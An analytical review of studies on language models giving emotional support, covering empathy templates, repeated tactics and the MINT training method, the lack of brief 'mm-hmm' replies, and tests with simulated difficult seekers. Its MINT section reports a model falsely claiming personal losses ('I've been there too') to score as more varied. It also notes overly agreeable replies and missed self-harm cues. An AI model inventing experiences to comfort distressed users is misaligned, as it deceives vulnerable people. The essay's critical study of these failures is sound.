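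Gueorguieva and colleagues credit the template for the models' high empathy ratings and don't present it as a defect. For most people, a reply is good if it first shows understanding of the problem and accepts the feeling, then offers help tied to their own situation. On this view, models have learned from human writing what tends to work and do it every time, while people do it only sometimes.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Readers liked the models' replies better, and those replies were more uniform than the human ones, but they also differed in other ways. Since 40% of the human replies in Study 1 also fit the longest template, a direct test would check whether readers preferred those to the other 60%.

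Uniformity also has an advantage. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) compared support for victims of verbal harassment written by language models, mental health professionals and other people, and found the models more consistent in the quality of their empathic features. In a service that answers thousands of people, this consistency means fewer careless replies. But the models were also far more cheerful. A word-counting program scored the emotional tone of their replies at 77, compared with 27 for the professionals, and a person who has just been harassed may not want such a cheerful reply.

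*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) says that standard emotional templates maintain a baseline of safety but can feel "mechanical". It recommends that developers stop rewarding generic phrases such as "I understand how you feel".

Replies probably feel more mechanical the more of them a seeker has read. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to miss the pattern the first few times but find it obvious later. Their raters were unlikely to tire of it because each read only four to eight replies, at least one of them written by a person. A seeker in a long conversation may read that many from one model in an evening.

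### From one turn to the next

Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with a seeker who first says that a manager keeps piling on work, then admits to a fear of seeming incompetent, and finally doesn't know where to start. The model paraphrases and validates in all three replies, including the third, when the seeker has almost asked for help with priorities.

To measure this, they define the *stickiness* of a tactic T as the probability that it appears in a supporter turn if it appeared in the supporter's previous turn:

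stickiness = P(T in turn t | T in turn t − 1)

In the better of Marta's two conversations, the supporter asks a question, paraphrases what she said, names her shame (which this scheme also counts as paraphrasing), and then makes a suggestion. The supporter had three chances to repeat a tactic in the next turn and did so once, with paraphrasing, so stickiness is 0.33.

The model conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and SENSE-7, a set of supportive conversations rated by their users. The researchers kept 322 in which at least two of three model judges classified the user as seeking emotional support. For the human side, they used the 50 Lend an Ear conversations. Small fine-tuned models labelled the tactics sentence by sentence, with an average F1 of 0.80.

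| Supporter | Pairs of turns | Shared word pairs | BERTScore | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

The models reused their tactics about twice as often as people did. BERTScore shows no such difference because it compares the meaning of words, and the same tactic can be applied to different subjects. For example, "Anyone would be scared of telling him" and "It makes sense that you miss your colleagues" both validate Marta, but the first is about her fear and the second is about missing her colleagues.

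Zhan and colleagues go too far when they call the repetition invisible to standard measures. By their own figures, consecutive model turns shared four to five times as many word pairs as consecutive human turns. Some of that overlap may come from the models' longer replies, which have more chances to share a phrase, but a simple word count still showed a difference.

### Frequency and persistence

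A tactic can have high stickiness simply because a supporter uses it often, even if using it in one turn doesn't make it more likely in the next. If advice appears in 80% of a supporter's turns and each turn is independent of the last, advice will follow advice 80% of the time, and its stickiness will be 0.80. The models in this study gave advice in 64–89% of their turns and information in 63–80%, so both tactics would have had high stickiness even if each turn were independent of the last.

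For this reason, Zhan and colleagues also plot a second probability, that a tactic appears when it was *absent* from the previous turn. If turns are independent, the two probabilities are equal. If the supporter tends to repeat what it did in the previous turn, the first probability is higher. In both rows below, advice appears in 80% of turns overall.

| Supporter | Advice after a turn with advice | Advice after a turn without it | Gap |
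|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the previous turn | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Tends to continue | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Only the gap shows persistence, and it was small for people and large for the models. So how often the models give advice doesn't fully explain their repetition, which answers the simplest version of the objection.

Pooling turns from different conversations can still create a gap. A supporter might correctly judge what each seeker wants, giving advice in 90% of turns to the half who want practical help and in 10% to the half who want to talk. Within each conversation, the turns are independent. In the pooled data, however, advice appears 82% of the time after a turn with advice and 18% of the time after a turn without it. This gap of 0.64 comes entirely from treating different people differently. Pooling would inflate the models' gap more than the human one, because real ChatGPT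 users bring all kinds of trouble and ask for all kinds of help, whereas everyone in Lend an Ear talked to a simulated seeker about a problem at work. Calculating the gap within each conversation and averaging the results would remove most of this effect.

The two sets of conversations also differ in other ways. The Lend an Ear supporters had four minutes and wrote about 21 words at a time, which left room for two tactics on average. A supporter who uses only two tactics per turn will seldom repeat one. The model judge's scores showed that these supporters weren't especially good at giving support, so their low stickiness isn't necessarily a standard for models to aim for. The models were also old ones, all in use by 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2), and three quarters of the model turns came from GPT-3.5. The template in single replies did persist in the newer models of Study 2, which gives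 some reason to expect repetition in their conversations too, but 0.50–0.56 can't be taken as a figure for current models.

### MINT, a reward for doing something different

To reduce the repetition, Zhan and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with a method they call MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training). At each point in a conversation, the model writes eight candidate replies. Each gets a reward, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

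The reward has up to three parts. The *quality reward* comes from PsychoCounsel, a model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies to judge which reply in a pair is better. The *divergence term* measures how far the mix of tactics has moved since the previous supporter turn. The *entropy term* measures how widely the reply spreads across the ten tactics, and is highest when all ten have equal shares. The researchers rescale each part to run from 0 to 1 within the group of eight, so that differences in units don't make one part dominate. They also reduce the reward for replies longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

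If P(k) is the share of tactic k in the previous turn and C(k) is its share in the current one, the divergence is

D = Σₖ C(k) ln[C(k) / P(k)]

up to a maximum of 5. A tactic missing from the previous turn would put a zero in the denominator, so the researchers add 0.1 to the count of every tactic. With ten tactics, this adds 1 to the total.

Suppose the previous turn had two sentences of advice and one of validation. The total is 3 + 1 = 4, so advice has a share of 2.1/4, validation has 1.1/4, and each of the other eight has 0.1/4. The table compares two possible next turns: one with the same mix, and one with two questions and one sentence of validation.

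| Tactic | Previous turn | Same mix | Questions and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| Validation | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Questioning | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With the same mix, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and D = 0. With the questions, only two rows contribute:

D = 0.525 ln(0.525/0.025) + 0.025 ln(0.025/0.525) = 0.5 × ln 21 ≈ 1.52

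Replacing the validation with a paraphrase as well would raise D to 2.12.

### What MINT improved

The researchers tested the models on the 315 supporter turns in Lend an Ear, using the model judge and the combined empathy score described earlier. The results below are for the 4B model. The last two columns show stickiness next to the share of the ten tactics that the average reply contains, which is the number of tactics per turn divided by ten.

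| Method | Words | Empathy | Tactics per turn | Share of the ten tactics | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Plain prompt | 75 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Prompt listing the tactics | 74 | 3.88 | 4.46 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| The same, plus tactics already used | 73 | 3.78 | 4.54 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Quality reward only | 205 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
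| Quality and divergence | 170 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Quality and entropy | 197 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All three | 183 | 4.08 | 7.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The best version combined quality and divergence. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised empathy by an average of 25% across the two model sizes and cut stickiness by 26% on the 4B model. On the 1.7B model, stickiness stayed at 0.51.

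Almost all of the gain in empathy came from the quality reward, and training on it alone reached 4.62. That training also made the replies longer and more repetitive. Adding the divergence term reversed this side effect, lowering stickiness from 0.67 to 0.42 without reducing empathy. It also reduced unsolicited advice, which the judge scored at 2.01 for the 4B model with the plain prompt, 1.73 after training for quality and 1.11 with divergence added. For models that advise too early, this reduction may be MINT's most useful result. The increase in questions was already present with the quality reward alone.

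A prompt listing the tactics already seen in the conversation lowered stickiness to 0.40 on both model sizes without any training, compared with MINT's 0.42 on the 4B model and 0.51 on the 1.7B model. Zhan and colleagues write that MINT beat every other method on both measures, but prompting did better on this one. The prompt barely changed the 4B model's empathy score, so MINT had the better combination of empathy and stickiness. These models could vary their tactics when told to, which counts against the idea that they lack the ability, at least for this simple kind of variety.

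The entropy term backfired because a model rewarded for breadth will use nearly all ten tactics in every reply, including talking about itself. The model's self-focus score rose from 1.08 to 4.23.

In every row of the table, stickiness is close to the share of the ten tactics that a reply contains. Chance would produce this, because a reply containing half of the tactics will contain about half of whichever ones came before. Stickiness exceeds the share of tactics by similar amounts for people (0.07) and for the plain prompt (0.10). In this experiment, most of the difference in stickiness between people and models comes from how many tactics the models put into each reply. Asking models to write less might increase variety as much as a new training method would.

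A larger problem with the stickiness figures for MINT is that the models wrote every reply as a continuation of a human conversation, in which a person had written the earlier supporter messages. In the researchers' worked examples, a reply's stickiness is the share of the human supporter's previous tactics that it contains. A score of 0.42 therefore measures how often MINT's model repeated a person's tactics, not how often it would repeat its own. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the model never saw its own replies. They chose this design because the seeker's recorded answer would have been meaningless after a different supporter message, and they decided against live tests because those would require distressed people to confide in an experimental system.

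In one transcript on Zhan and colleagues' project page, a seeker has just lost a job. MINT's first reply uses eight of the ten tactics, its second uses all ten, and its third uses seven. "You're not alone in this" and "You've got this" appear in all three. A seeker reading these replies in a row wouldn't find them varied, and the plain model's replies to the same seeker are less repetitive. This is one conversation, though, and MINT had no way to avoid repeating itself because it couldn't see its earlier replies.

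### Whether seekers want novelty

The evidence from seekers is slight. In the 69 SENSE-7 conversations, users rated whether they would use the AI again. The rank correlation between that rating and stickiness was −0.287 (p = 0.017), so users were somewhat less willing to return after more repetitive conversations. Zhan and colleagues call this direct evidence that repetition has consequences, but it was the only significant result among eight tests. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 13% chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck. The other three ratings also fell as stickiness rose, which weakly supports their view. However, long, crowded replies tend to have high stickiness, and users may dislike them for their length, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of repetition.

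A supporter can also have good reasons to repeat a tactic. When Marta says she is afraid her husband will look at her differently, the supporter has just paraphrased, and the best reply paraphrases again by naming her shame. MINT's divergence term would give that reply 0, but it would give 1.20 to advice to update her CV, a question, or a story about being laid off. The calculation uses only the supporter's last two turns, not what the seeker said in between, so only the quality reward can distinguish a change that answers the seeker from one that ignores her. Because the term compares each turn only with the one before it, a supporter who alternated between advice and reassurance for an hour would still get the full novelty score every turn.

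One of the human conversations on the project page illustrates the same point. A seeker feels detached from everything. The supporter asks a question, then writes "I know what you need". When the seeker objects that it isn't that simple, the supporter advises turning to Jesus Christ and gives supporting information. Stickiness is zero because no tactic appears twice in a row, yet the seeker has told the supporter almost nothing. In another conversation, the supporter only asks questions for three turns, so stickiness is 1. The questions are clumsy (one is "Nepotism?"), but the seeker moves from disappointment over a promotion to a suspicion of racial discrimination, which is probably what they most needed to say.

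A reward for novelty can also push a model towards tactics that there is good reason to avoid. In the conversation about the lost job, MINT's model tells the seeker that "a few years back, I faced a similar loss". In the other two transcripts it says "I've been there too", once about feeling unseen in its career. The taggers label some of these lines as self-disclosure, a tactic that people use often and plain models hardly use, so those lines make a reply look more varied. But the model's claims are false, and a seeker who believed them would take comfort from something that never happened.

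## Knowing when a brief reply is enough

A *minimal response* is a very short turn, such as "mm-hmm" or "that sounds hard", that lets the seeker go on talking. Counsellors learn to use these responses, even though a reply of only "I see" uses none of the ten empathy tactics. Qi (2026) found in *When Less Is More* that counselling conversations written by language models contain almost no minimal responses, and that GPT-5.4 didn't use them unless told to.

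### What a brief reply does

Researchers who study conversation call "mm-hmm" a *continuer*. *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak* (Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter, 2024) explains that speech contains points where a listener may take over but doesn't have to. A listener who uses a continuer at one of these points lets the speaker keep talking. Gaps in ordinary talk seldom last more than about a second, but *Silence after narratives by patients in psychodynamic psychotherapy* describes therapists using longer silences, alongside continuers, to get a client to say more.

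People often send a long story over several messages, and a chatbot answers every message, so a brief reply is the closest it can come to waiting. In one of Qi's Japanese examples, a client writes that the boss explains the purpose of the work, "but", and stops there. The counsellor answers "mm-hm", and the client goes on to say that the boss never explains how to do it. A paragraph of sympathy would have given the client something to respond to before they had finished the complaint.

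The same could happen to Marta when she admits that her husband thinks she is at work. If the model replies "That sounds lonely", she might go straight on to her father's unemployment. But if it validates her feelings, praises her courage and asks how her marriage has been, she would probably answer that question instead.

Long replies also require attention that a distressed person may not have. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 advise simulated caregivers who had just learned of a relative's dementia. All four models wrote more than the caregivers did and started solving problems before exploring the situation.

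### Counting brief replies in seven datasets

Qi searched for minimal responses in two stages. Simple rules selected counsellor turns of at most 15 characters in Chinese and Japanese, or ten words in English. The client's next message had to contain at least ten characters or five words, as a sign that the client had kept talking. Keyword lists then removed questions, suggestions, thanks, greetings and similar turns.

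In the second stage, GPT-5.4-mini used the surrounding messages to classify each remaining turn as an acknowledgement ("mm-hmm"), a brief empathic or reflective remark ("You felt completely alone") or some other short turn, such as a plain "yes" to a question. Qi counted the acknowledgements and the empathic or reflective remarks as minimal responses. A manual check of 100 examples per category in each human dataset supported more than 94% of the labels. The check could not detect brief replies that the keyword lists had already removed, so the counts may be too low.

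| Dataset | Origin | Counsellor turns | Minimal responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | Model-written, English | 491,304 | 3 | 0.00% |
| SmileChat | Model-written, Chinese | 309,698 | 69 | 0.02% |
| PsyDTCorpus | Model-written, Chinese | 86,054 | 1 | 0.00% |
| CPsyCounD | Model-written, Chinese | 24,220 | 1 | 0.00% |
| PsyDial | Rewritten real text chats, Chinese | 90,031 | 3,639 | 4.0% |
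| KokoroChat | Role-played text chats, Japanese | 237,735 | 11,302 | 4.8% |
| AnnoMI | Transcribed speech, English | 4,859 | 1,005 | 20.7% |

The four model-written datasets contain 74 minimal responses in 911,276 turns, or about one in 12,000. The rule about the client's next message can't explain why they are so rare, because the simulated clients usually write more than enough to satisfy it. In CPsyCounD, for example, their messages average 33 characters.

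However, none of the three human datasets is an unaltered record of real counselling. AnnoMI consists of demonstrations by professionals, according to *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In *KokoroChat* (2025), also led by Qi, trained counsellors played both counsellor and client. Qiu and Lan (2025) based *PsyDial* on real sessions, but had GPT-4o write new client messages to protect privacy. They then refined the counsellors' replies to fit, which lengthened the replies from 24 to 31 characters on average.

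Real text chats contain more brief replies than Qi's figures for text suggest. *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling* (2023) reports that annotators labelled 12% of counsellor utterances (3,485 of 29,399) in the original sessions behind PsyDial as minimal encouragement, three times the share Qi found in the rewritten version. Some of the difference must come from Qi's stricter rules, but the rewriting may also have removed brief replies. Shah et al. (2022) report in *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* that replies such as "Okay" and "Hmm" made up about 7% of turns on 7 Cups, a site where volunteers chat with people in distress. So minimal responses aren't limited to spoken conversation, though the 21% in AnnoMI would be a poor target for a chatbot.

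It is less clear that these replies help. Across 63,012 rated 7 Cups chats, each additional "okay" or "hmm" was associated with 0.8% higher odds of a satisfied rating, which was not significant at the 5% level. But Shah et al. counted how often volunteers used such turns without separating well-timed ones from lazy ones.

### What models write at the same point

Qi then had models write the next reply in 284 Chinese, 300 Japanese and 299 English conversations, each cut off just before a counsellor's minimal response. In the *general prompt*, Qi told the model only that it was a professional counsellor and should write the next response. The *instructional prompt* added that while a client is expressing emotions or describing experiences, the model should mainly use a short response such as "Mm-hmm" or "I see", and say more only when truly necessary.

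GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each reply was a minimal response. They also rated how likely it was to interrupt the client, on a scale from 0 to 5, and its quality, up to a maximum of 2.25. The table gives the averages of their scores.

| Language and writer | Minimal responses | Interruption | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: GPT-5.4, general prompt | 0% | 3.62 | 2.23 |
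| Chinese: GPT-5.4, instructional prompt | 97% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Chinese: counsellors | 100% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Japanese: GPT-5.4, general prompt | 0% | 2.81 | 2.12 |
| Japanese: GPT-5.4, instructional prompt | 82% | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Japanese: counsellors | 100% | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| English: Llama 3 8B, general prompt | 0% | 3.94 | 1.98 |
| English: Llama 3 8B, instructional prompt | 95% | 0.18 | 0.73 |
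| English: counsellors | 100% | 0.02 | 0.68 |

With the general prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 132 Chinese characters where the counsellors had written five. When told to prefer minimal responses, it wrote one in 97% of the Chinese cases. Qi concludes that strong models can write brief replies but struggle to determine when one is appropriate.

The results fit that conclusion, but a simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 answers every message in full by default. It wasn't brief once in 584 conversations, and a model that judged each time whether to be brief, even badly, should still have been brief occasionally. The general prompt didn't mention brief replies, and a request for a counsellor's response may imply a substantial one. A third prompt, which said that a brief reply was acceptable without recommending it, would help to show whether GPT-5.4 misjudges when to be brief or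 doesn't make that judgement at all.

Some smaller models also had trouble following the instruction. With it, minimal responses rose to only 24% for Qwen3 8B in Chinese and 35% for a Japanese version of Llama 3.1. Llama 3 8B did much better in English, perhaps because AnnoMI's transcripts often mark an unfinished sentence with a hyphen. Qi did not test GPT-5.4 in English.

### The missing control

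The counsellor had been brief in every conversation in this test, so a program that answered "mm-hmm" to everything would have scored 100%. The 97% therefore can't show whether the instructed GPT-5.4 recognised the right moment to be brief or had simply become brief everywhere. Being brief everywhere would be a serious problem. For example, "I see" would be a terrible reply to a client described in the study of the original Chinese sessions, who asks for concrete advice and complains that the counsellor only ever offers comfort.

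The missing control is a second set of conversations, from the same datasets, in which the counsellor gave a full reply. They should match the existing ones in the length of the client's last message and the point reached in the session. The models would get the same instructional prompt for both sets. Two invented results show why both are necessary:

| Model | Brief where the counsellor was brief | Brief where the counsellor was not | Difference |
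|---|---|---|---|
| Brief everywhere | 97% | 95% | 2 points |
| Chooses the moment | 97% | 15% | 82 points |

Qi's experiment measures only the first column of percentages, which is the same for both models.

Umair and colleagues used a design of this kind for speech. They had 118 people listen to recorded conversations and say "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt a response was possible, then counted the points where enough listeners agreed as correct. Models had to decide after every word whether a response was possible there, so most of the test consisted of moments when the right answer was no. The models of 2024 did poorly, but that is weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would do in a text chat. Using many listeners would improve Qi's test too, since one counsellor's "mm-hmm" doesn't prove that a longer reply would have been wrong.

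The interruption scores need similar caution. Qi's filter kept only brief replies after which the client went on talking, so brief replies that didn't work are missing. The judges also saw the client's next message, which continued from the counsellor's brief reply, so any long reply placed before it would tend to look like an interruption. In the Chinese data, GPT-4o wrote that message with the counsellor's whole side of the conversation in its prompt, so the message is weak evidence that a real client wanted to go on.

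### Why the counsellors got low marks

When GPT-5.4 began to behave like the Chinese counsellors, its quality score fell from 2.23, almost the maximum, to 0.41. The counsellors themselves scored 0.46. A developer who used this score to choose between the two prompts would pick the one that never produced a minimal response.

The score comes from *CPsyCoun* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and averages marks for comprehensiveness (out of 2), professionalism (out of 3), authenticity (out of 3) and safety (out of 1). Much of the fall in score follows from the judge's questions. The judge has to decide whether a reply reflects the client's basic information, shows an ability to diagnose problems and uses professional techniques. "Mm-hmm" does none of these, so even a fair judge would give it few marks.

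The authenticity scores are harder to justify. One of the three points is for avoiding long statements and resembling a real counselling session. GPT-5.4's long Chinese replies averaged 2.97 out of 3 for authenticity, while the counsellors' replies averaged 0.59. Yet when Zhang and colleagues had a model write counselling dialogues, they asked it to keep each turn under 50 characters where possible, well below GPT-5.4's 132. The judges apparently gave long replies the point for avoiding long statements, even though their prompt also included an instruction not to let length influence them. They scored all the replies to a conversation together, which may have made a one-word reply look worse beside several paragraphs.

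Model judges favour length elsewhere too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling a reply's length was associated with a gain of 0.59 points on the scoring rubric, and 1.23 points in six-turn conversations. A longer medical answer may contain more useful information, so this isn't all bias. People also favour length, but less strongly. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) put the bias towards longer spoken replies at 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for human ones, so replacing model judges with human onlookers would only partly fix the problem. A minimal response is meant to let the client say more, so a better test would score the next few messages as well as the reply.

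### How the habit passes from model to model

The way researchers generate counselling dialogues leaves little room for brief turns. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model written reports of counselling cases, which contained no dialogue, and had it reconstruct each conversation in 5 to 15 rounds. In those rounds the counsellor had to take the client's history, identify the problem, carry out a plan and review the work. In the resulting dataset, CPsyCounD, 44% of counsellor turns end with a question mark, compared with 67% in PsyDTCorpus. Unlike the models in the earlier tests, these simulated counsellors ask many questions, but they hardly ever just listen.

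Counsellors in CPsyCounD also write longer messages than clients, the reverse of real counselling. Their messages average 53 characters, while clients' average 33. In the original sessions behind PsyDial, clients averaged the same 33 characters per message, but counsellors averaged 24.

A model fine-tuned on such data gets almost no examples in which "mm-hmm" is the right answer. Two Chinese models trained on synthetic counselling data, SoulChat2.0 and MindChat, gave minimal responses in 0% and 0.35% of Qi's test cases. Training with rewards can also discourage brief replies. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models, which score replies during training, also favour longer ones. MINT's quality reward, for example, made replies much longer.

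Retraining on human data can make models give minimal responses more often. Qi retrained a Chinese model on PsyDial and a Japanese one on KokoroChat, after removing every conversation that contained a test case. The Chinese model then gave minimal responses in 13% of cases and the Japanese one in 83%. The Japanese result is more informative because Qi also tested that model before retraining, when it gave minimal responses in only 3% of cases with the general prompt.

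This result is also the best sign in the study that a model can learn timing. Only about 5% of the counsellor turns in KokoroChat are minimal responses, so a model that had learned only how often to use them would have been brief in about 5% of the test cases. The model trained on KokoroChat was brief in 83% of them without any instruction, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the situations in which counsellors are brief. Unfinished messages, like the one about the boss, may have made this easier. PsyDial probably has fewer unfinished messages because GPT-4o wrote its clients' messages, and that could be one reason the Chinese model learned less.

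## Seekers who resist help

Some seekers give very short answers, turn down every suggestion or doubt that a chatbot can help anyone. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems with simulated seekers who behave this way. Nearly all the systems scored far lower than they did with cooperative seekers, and none improved the seekers' mood much. The lower scores probably reflect a real weakness in the systems, but the simulator's rules account for much of the failure to improve mood.

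### Why simulated seekers cooperate

Developers train language models to be helpful and polite, and the models stay that way even when they play a seeker who is neither. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes simulators drifting back towards the assistant's role and producing long, polite turns full of explanation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that about 15% of real customers' turns were short, compared with 1% of turns by customers simulated by GPT-4o, and that real customers were more likely to say things like "This is ridiculous". The study concludes that simulators create an "easy mode" for the systems they test.

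Simulated counselling clients also cooperate too readily. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had several of them talk to SoulChat2.0, a Chinese model fine-tuned for counselling. A widely used simulator that relies on a written profile cooperated in 88% of its reactions. ResistClient, which the team trained on counselling conversations with resistance written into them, cooperated in 61%. Counsellors also rated ResistClient more realistic, at 2.39 out of 3 against 1.87. The 61% figure may not match real clients, however, because 95% of the training conversations contained resistance.

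In tests, a compliant client makes any supporter look effective. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Clients Stop Following* that simulated clients often resist at first but give in after a few turns, which looks like therapeutic progress. Cooperation can also hide differences between supporters. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, the supporter models scored similarly with cooperative seekers, but their ranking changed noticeably with more varied seekers.

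### Eight counsellors play the difficult client

To find out what makes a seeker hard to help, Yang and colleagues recruited eight counsellors with doctoral-level training in psychology and at least three years of practice. Each counsellor played difficult clients, based on people they had met at work, in conversations with three of the study's eight Chinese-language systems, without knowing which ones. Seven of the systems specialised in counselling or emotional support, and the eighth was Doubao, the general AI assistant that respondents used most in the team's survey of 500 people. The counsellors rated each conversation and then discussed it in an interview of about 45 minutes.

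The researchers identified six kinds of difficult behaviour. The examples below paraphrase a conversation in which a counsellor played a depressed student.

| Behaviour | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk signals | Hints of danger that call for extra caution | Mentions that self-harm brings relief |
| Low engagement | Minimal or vague answers | Can't say what is wrong, just feels depressed |
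| Resistance to support | Rejecting or challenging attempts to help | Facing it together is easy to say, but how would you help? |
| Limited self-disclosure | Holding back important information or avoiding the main issue | Quarrelled with a boyfriend for "many reasons" |
| Emotional dysregulation | Unstable or very intense emotion | Can't bear to go on with the conversation |
| Cognitive extremity | Rigid, absolute or very negative interpretations | Without him, the future has no meaning |

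The counsellors named four recurring failures, and the supporter in this conversation shows most of them. One failure is to miss signs of danger. When the student mentions self-harm, the supporter apologises for any discomfort its question may have caused and asks whether anything else helps, but doesn't ask whether the student is safe. The counsellors said other systems had treated indirect signs of danger as ordinary distress or even as a casual goodbye.

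Systems also took remarks literally and missed the feeling behind them. For example, a supporter asks about daily habits, the student answers irritably that they consist of going to class, and the supporter asks how the student views the decision to go to class. A third complaint was that systems gave advice too early, typically after a sentence of sympathy. The supporter recommends deep breathing before the student has explained why they are depressed.

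The last failure was generic or overly agreeable support. After the student challenged the supporter to say how it could help, it thanked the student for their trust, and the student replied that they had none. In other conversations, systems sided with the seeker so strongly that the counsellors thought the responses could reinforce a one-sided view of a conflict.

### A seeker built to get worse

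Eight counsellors can't test every new model, so Yang and colleagues built a simulator that imitates what they did. It has three parts.

First, GPT-5.4 converts a profile from an existing Chinese dataset into a standard format. The profile includes the seeker's age, occupation and other personal details, and describes their problem.

The second part is an emotion controller. Before each seeker message, it reads the profile, the conversation so far and the seeker's previous emotion. It then selects a new emotion from a fixed list, explains why the emotion changed or stayed the same, and describes what the seeker is thinking. A good reply from the supporter can normally improve the emotion, but each update has a 0.3 chance of *deterioration*, when the new emotion must be worse than the last. The prompt gives five rough levels, in order of increasing severity: neutral or curious, annoyance,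 disappointment, anger or sadness, and disgust or grief.

The third part is a language model that plays the seeker and writes the message. Its prompt sets how actively the seeker takes part, how much they resist and reveal, and how they express themselves (tersely or vaguely, for example). The seeker can end the conversation after getting enough help or losing hope of getting any.

In Marta's better conversation, the supporter remarks that she has kept her secret since Friday, and she goes on to say what hurts. Under deterioration, the controller would have to make her feel worse because of that same remark. She might decide that the supporter is only repeating her words and answer, "Yes, I just told you that."

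The underlying model's safety training prevents the simulator from producing high-risk signals, so the results don't cover the most serious failure that the counsellors found.

### Scores with cooperative and difficult seekers

The researchers chose 50 challenging profiles and ran each one twice with every system. In one run, the seeker model had only the profile, which made it cooperative. In the other, it also had the behaviour controls and the emotion controller. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the seeker in both runs, and conversations lasted up to 20 turns.

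A single model judge, Qwen3-Max, scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on each scale. Ten scales came from EmoHarbor, the test by Ye and colleagues described earlier. The researchers added four for the difficult seekers that correspond to the counsellors' complaints: understanding deeper emotions, guiding the seeker to explore the problem, balancing sympathy with other points of view, and grounding support in what the seeker has said.

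Each cell gives the score with cooperative seekers, then with difficult ones. "Adaptive strategies" is the scale for changing approach to suit the seeker.

| System | Empathy | Adaptive strategies | Engagement | Mood improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 / 3.12 | 5.00 / 3.02 | 4.94 / 1.82 | 4.88 / 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.92 / 2.88 | 4.92 / 2.52 | 4.88 / 1.68 | 4.76 / 1.54 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 5.00 / 2.76 | 5.00 / 2.40 | 5.00 / 1.70 | 4.98 / 1.38 |
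| GPT-4o | 4.28 / 2.06 | 3.52 / 1.46 | 3.60 / 1.20 | 3.42 / 1.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.72 / 2.08 | 2.56 / 1.22 | 2.84 / 1.24 | 2.52 / 1.12 |
| SoulChat2.0 (specialised) | 4.44 / 2.04 | 3.78 / 1.22 | 3.66 / 1.12 | 3.24 / 1.02 |
| EmoLLM (specialised) | 3.74 / 1.94 | 2.84 / 1.30 | 2.96 / 1.12 | 2.70 / 1.00 |
| PsyChat (specialised) | 1.96 / 1.62 | 1.16 / 1.14 | 1.26 / 1.12 | 1.10 / 1.06 |

With cooperative seekers, the best general models score so close to 5 that their scores barely differ. GPT-5.4 did best overall with difficult seekers, but its score for mood improvement fell 69% from 4.88. The largest possible fall was 80%, because the scale starts at 1. PsyChat's scores were already so low with cooperative seekers that they had little room to fall, so its small losses don't mean that it copes well with difficult people.

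The systems stayed coherent and mostly inoffensive. GPT-5.4 still scored 4.32 for consistency and 4.06 for safety, which here means respecting the seeker's boundaries. It scored only 2.04 for guiding the seeker to explore the problem, and that was the highest score of any system. The supporter prompt had told the models to ask open questions and not to rush into advice, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the low score.

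### What happens after advice is rejected

Yang and colleagues published conversations in which GPT-5.4 and EmoLLM respond to the same kind of seeker, a man caught between his mother and his wife in a dispute over childcare.

GPT-5.4 begins with sympathy and asks whether the arguments or his role as go-between is harder to bear. He replies that he wants to know what to do and asks how the question helps. GPT-5.4 concedes that it didn't help much. It suggests that he speak to each woman separately and narrow the dispute to one or two matters, such as feeding and sleep, and it drafts what he could say to his mother. When he worries about seeming ungrateful, it softens the wording. Later he objects that his mother will be angry whatever he says, so GPT-5.4 drops the aim of persuading her and suggests he make clear that he and his wife will decide.

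EmoLLM advises the seeker to find a balance and communicate. He answers that if communicating were that easy, he wouldn't be upset. It then recommends "I" statements, which he dismisses as standard advice. Next it suggests deep breathing, patience and five quiet minutes a day. He replies that he doesn't have five quiet minutes, because his mother may explode and his wife may cry at any moment. EmoLLM then recommends professional help for the third time.

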